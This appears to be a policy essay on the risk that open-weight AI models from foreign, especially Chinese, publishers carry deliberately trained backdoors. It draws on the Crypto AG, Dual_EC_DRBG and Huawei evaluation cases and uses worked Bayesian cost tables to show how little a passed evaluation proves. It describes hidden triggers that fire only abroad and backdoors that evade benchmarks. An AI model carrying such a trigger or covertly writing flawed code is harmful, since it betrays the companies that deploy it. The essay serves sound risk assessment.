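A checklist at least makes the guesses explicit. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published one for deciding which telecommunications suppliers are "high risk vendors." Its criteria include the vendor's scale in British networks and elsewhere, and the quality and transparency of its engineering. A similar list for model publishers would cover how widely companies use the model, how much the publisher discloses about training, how it has behaved in the past, and how much control its government has over it. A company could use such a list to rank publishers, but not to calculate the probability of sabotage.

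Lohn (2026), testifying before the same commission as Staheli, argued that the Chinese government also worries about foreign models, including the possibility that their developers could trigger them. A Chinese bank considering an American open-weight model would go through the same list and might well estimate a higher probability of sabotage than an American bank would.

### Reasons to raise it

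China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. In a 2018 letter quoted by Computer Weekly, the NCSC warned that Chinese law gave the state "wide ranging powers of compulsion" over companies and individuals. These powers make a publisher more likely to comply with a request for sabotage, but they aren't evidence that anyone has made such a request.

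Democratic governments also have powers of this kind. A 2018 Australian law lets the government order technology companies to build new capabilities for its agencies, but not to create a systemic weakness. In 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest cloud encryption from British users after the British government reportedly issued a secret order for access. But Apple could respond publicly and go to court, and a Chinese company would have much less freedom to do either. I'd therefore give the legal difference real weight, though less than people who treat China's 2017 law as proof of sabotage.

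States have sabotaged products through their suppliers, and two of the best-documented cases are Western. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries over several decades. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought it in 1970 and had it rig machines so they could read customers' messages. Most of the staff didn't know, and the full story came out only in 2020.

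The other case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption relies on. NIST, the US standards agency, published it as a standard in 2006. A year later, two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that made the output predictable. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the National Security Agency had done this, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014. No test of the generator's output could have shown whether anyone held the secret number.

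These cases show that governments will sabotage a product when it is valuable enough, and that the government responsible may not be the supplier's own. Many of Crypto AG's customers had trusted it because Switzerland was neutral. The rate of sabotage can't be estimated from these cases, because nobody can count the sabotaged products that remain secret or the suppliers that intelligence agencies left alone. Both products were also unusually attractive targets because they existed to protect secrets. A coding assistant that writes login pages for thousands of companies may be nearly as attractive, and becomes more so as more companies adopt it.

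The distillation campaigns also make sabotage somewhat more likely. NSA, CISA and FBI consider it likely that the Chinese government knew about them, which suggests that these companies are willing to break foreign rules and that officials tolerate it. But a company that copies a rival to sell a better product has a commercial motive, and sabotage would put that product at risk.

### Reasons to lower it

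A publisher caught sabotaging its model would probably lose its foreign business. That loss would matter more to publishers that earn money abroad, as Moonshot hopes to. According to Just Security, Kimi K3's license requires any company with over $20 million in annual revenue that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. The House Homeland Security Committee says that leading Chinese developers are running at heavy losses, supported by state funds and subsidized computing. If that's right, the risk of losing customers may deter them less than it would an ordinary company.

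Releasing the weights also gives everyone permanent access to the evidence of any sabotage. If a saboteur publishes weights with a backdoor in 2026, copies will still be on thousands of disks in 2036, when newer methods might find it. An attacker who controlled a hosted model could alter the answers sent to one customer for one afternoon and leave no evidence. The hosted service is better suited to a targeted attack, so a user who downloads the weights instead of using the publisher's service has already avoided the more likely kind of sabotage.

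Publishers use their own models, so a clumsy backdoor could damage their products or their neighbors'. This is only slightly reassuring, because a saboteur can choose a trigger that occurs only abroad or keep a clean copy for use at home.

The main reason to think sabotage was unlikely may be that attackers have easier options. They can send phishing emails, buy stolen passwords, or exploit accidental flaws in software. A government that wants to get into one company next month would be unlikely to train a model, release it and hope the company adopts it. A backdoor in weights makes more sense for a government that wants access to many companies at some unknown future date.

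### The public record

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown a deliberate backdoor in a widely used open-weight frontier model. Three companies have reported differences in code security, but these don't establish intent. Neither Just Security's essay nor news coverage of the House report describes a confirmed case.

War on the Rocks correctly warns that a compromised model can pass leading safety benchmarks, and calls this "not a theoretical problem." Its evidence includes a count by the security company Protect AI of over 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for downloading models. But Protect AI's scanner mainly looks for unsafe code packaged with a model, such as a file that runs commands when someone opens it. Ordinary security tools can find such code, which is a real danger but has little to do with behavior that someone has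 trained into the weights.

The lack of a confirmed case is some evidence that sabotage is rare, but less than it seems. Suppose publishers have released 60 widely used frontier models, and outside scrutiny would have exposed any backdoor in them. Finding none would then put an upper limit of about 5% on the share with backdoors, by the same calculation as for rare accidental failures. If scrutiny would have exposed only one backdoor in ten, the limit would rise to about 49%. Both figures treat the models as independent, although many come from the same few publishers. So the record can't justify a prior of 1%, let alone 0.1%. Anyone who uses a prior that low is relying on judgments about motive and opportunity, which may be sensible.

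### Britain's Huawei centre

Britain spent a decade examining products from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, with far better access than any outsider has to how a language model is made. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned and funded the centre and supplied it with source code. The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services.

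Huawei's ownership of the centre led a parliamentary committee to doubt early on that it could be independent of the company's headquarters. The committee wanted the staff to work for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, or at least wanted stronger oversight. The National Security Adviser reviewed the centre in response (UK Government, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*, 2013). In 2014 the government set up an oversight board, with a senior Huawei executive as deputy chair, and hired Ernst & Young to audit the centre's independence every year.

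The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated." Two years later, the board's report for 2017–18 gave "only limited assurance." The board had lost confidence because the centre was doing its job and had exposed problems in Huawei's engineering.

The centre had 39 staff by the end of 2019 and completed 42 product evaluations that year. It found default passwords, weak cryptography, and memory errors in parts of the equipment that anyone on the public network could reach. When Huawei fixed one group of critical vulnerabilities, it introduced another major problem. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* described "serious and systematic defects in Huawei's software engineering and cyber security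 competence." The board said it could "only provide limited assurance" that Britain could manage all the risks in the long term.

According to the 2020 report, the NCSC "does not believe that the defects identified are a result of Chinese state interference." This judgment covers only the defects the centre found. It doesn't rule out sabotage elsewhere in Huawei's products, and it doesn't accuse Huawei of any. The NCSC added that a range of actors could exploit the defects, though to its knowledge nobody had done so in Britain. A government with good hackers may not need to plant a flaw in equipment that already has flaws like these.

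Reading the source code was useful only if the equipment in British networks ran that same code. The centre had confirmed this for eight product builds by the end of 2019, and each check was a special project. Huawei had also supplied five different versions of its 5G base station to four British operators, so the centre had to study all five. Weights are easier in this respect, because a checksum shows that the tested file is the one in use, and everybody can download the same file. But nobody can read weights the way the centre's analysts could read source code.

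In July 2020 the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products because of American sanctions, not because of the defects the centre had found. New US trade rules were forcing Huawei to replace components, and the NCSC doubted that it and the centre could still provide enough assurance. The advice was likely to leave the centre with far fewer new products to evaluate. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* records that Huawei fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020, but the board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

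Assurance in the Huawei case was limited mainly by poor engineering, so the case doesn't measure how well experts can find deliberate backdoors. It is still a useful comparison. A team of cleared specialists read the supplier's source code for years, and their overseers would only partly vouch for the result. An evaluator who has tested a language model with a few thousand prompts should be at least as cautious.

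### What people propose to do

In a joint report of November 2026, the chairmen of two House committees treat Huawei as a warning about delay. The House intelligence committee called Huawei and ZTE equipment a threat in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairmen think models will be harder to remove because they are harder to trace.

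Finding 5 of the report, on growing risk, combines the models' increasing capability with the concern that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in their behavior, which applies to any publisher's weights. The chairmen made a stronger claim about the models' purpose in their letter to Airbnb, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They wrote that companies adopting Chinese models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state." According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, the investigation focused on where the models came from, their data and training, possible distillation, and how companies acquire them. Those subjects are useful for judging a publisher, but they can't show that a particular file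 contains a planted behavior.

The report's twelve recommendations don't depend on such proof. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them, including a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic evaluation. Barring a supplier from sensitive work can make sense even when sabotage is unlikely, if the possible damage is large enough.

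Some of the concerns don't involve sabotage and would remain even if the probability of a planted backdoor were zero. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, distinguishes the Chinese government's direct use of AI systems from the effects of their spread. It argues that "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger," widespread adoption creates dependence and carries security flaws into foreign systems.

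Just Security's essay proposes to test Chinese models, turn the results into standards, and then restrict the models that fail. It opposes an immediate ban because nobody can recall weights already downloaded, and because a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to allies. It cites two legal precedents for later restrictions. In June 2024 the Commerce Department barred the products of one company, the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, regardless of how well they performed, because Russian law could compel the company to help the intelligence services and its software had deep access to users' computers. In January 2025 the department restricted a whole category of technology, connected vehicles from suppliers under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction.

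The Kaspersky decision is hard to reconcile with the rest of the proposal. If a model that meets the standards counts as safe, its publisher's nationality shouldn't matter, but the Commerce Department barred Kaspersky because of its nationality. For planted behavior, the department's reasoning seems sounder, since passing an evaluation is such weak evidence against careful sabotage. The drawback is that an honest company can do nothing to clear its name.

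Defenders of open use focus more on what the user controls. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Axios that "open-source models that are excellent should be used." Just Security's author concedes, as Hartford argues about DeepSeek, that weights running on a company's own machines send no data to China. Open models also save users a lot of money, and Airbnb has publicly called Alibaba's Qwen models "fast and cheap." None of this would stop a coding assistant from writing a flawed login page in 2028. The defenders are probably right about a company that uses a model to sort customer complaints, though the chairmen's view is probably right for a power grid.

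### What is left after a pass

The prior and the test's detection power can now go into Bayes' rule together. The table assumes that a sound model always passes.

| Probability of sabotage before the test | After a pass, detection power 5% | After a pass, detection power 50% | After a pass, detection power 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.050% | 0.010% |
| 1% | 0.95% | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

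Someone who starts with a 0.1% probability of sabotage and sees a clean result from a nearly useless test ends up with about the same estimate as someone who starts at 1% and sees a clean result from an excellent test. At the detection rates experimenters have measured so far, a careful saboteur belongs in the left or middle column, so a user's final estimate depends mostly on the prior. Users who report only the final estimate leave out the number that most affects it.

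The table also treats every route as equally easy to detect. Outsiders who poison training data can't test the finished model, and neither can most insiders, so their backdoors are more likely to show. Suppose the test has a 50% chance of catching a backdoor from these people and a 5% chance of catching one from the publisher's leaders. If the invented 1% chance of sabotage from earlier is split evenly between the two groups, a pass lowers it to about 0.73%, and the leaders account for about two-thirds of that. Testing therefore helps most against outsiders and most insiders, whom an honest publisher is also trying to stop.

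### Turning a probability into a decision

Suppose a company has reached 0.95%, from a 1% prior and a test with 5% detection power. It thinks that if the model is sabotaged, there is a 10% chance that the company is among the targets, and that an attack would cost it $50 million. The expected loss is

0.0095 × 0.10 × $50,000,000 = $47,500

If the model saves the company $200,000 compared with the best alternative over the same period, using it is worthwhile. If it saves $20,000, it isn't. (A company that a $50 million loss would bankrupt should count the loss as more than $50 million.)

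A test with 90% detection power would cut this company's expected loss to about $5,000, so the test would be worth up to about $42,500 to the company. Few companies could develop such a test for that amount, but a public institute could share its results with everyone. The combined savings of about 1,400 such companies would equal the $60 million a year that Just Security's author thinks the American institute needs. However, nobody has shown that $60 million would buy 90% detection power against careful sabotage.

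A company can also calculate the probability of sabotage at which the model stops being worthwhile. This is the saving divided by the loss the company should expect if the model is sabotaged. The figures below are again invented.

| Use | Saving over the alternative | Chance of being a target, if sabotaged | Loss if attacked | Highest acceptable probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing internal meetings | $20,000 | 10% | $1 million | 20% |
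| Writing code for a company's website | $200,000 | 10% | $50 million | 4% |
| Writing control software for a power grid | $200,000 | 50% | $5 billion | 0.008% |

After a pass, all nine probabilities of sabotage are low enough for the meeting summaries but too high for the power grid, even with a 0.1% prior and a 90% test. People whose priors about the publisher differ a hundredfold should therefore still agree about both of these uses. They may disagree only about the website, where a user who started at 10% would need a much better test than a user who started at 1%.

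British telecommunications policy once restricted high-risk vendors roughly according to the damage they could do. In early 2020, according to evidence published by the UK Parliament, the government's review recommended excluding them from the security-critical core of networks, sensitive locations, and safety-critical networks. They could supply up to 35% of the equipment in the outer part of the network, which connects phones to masts. A vendor's probability of sabotage was the same in both places, but sabotage in the restricted areas could do more damage.

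Companies can also reduce the damage by restricting what a model is allowed to do. Suppose the company in the example stops its coding assistant from publishing code, denies it access to passwords, and has a security engineer review everything that handles logins or payments. If this cuts the loss from an attack to $2 million, the expected loss falls from $47,500 to $1,900, even though the model is just as likely to be sabotaged. The restrictions are worthwhile if they cost less than $45,600, including any loss from making the assistant less useful. They also limit the damage from accidental failures.

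Restrictions work best when the harm would come from the model's own actions, such as uploading a file. They do less about harm in what it produces, because a flawed login page leaves the restricted environment as soon as the company ships it. Somebody has to check the code, and a company might be tempted to use another model for that. In a 2018 letter, the NCSC advised that ZTE's equipment posed risks that Britain couldn't mitigate. This was partly because protection against outside interference with one vendor depends on having others that aren't exposed to the same interference, and British networks already contained a lot of Huawei equipment. Similarly, if a company's main worry is that a government could compel its model's publisher, a reviewing model from another publisher under the same government would add much less protection than one from elsewhere.
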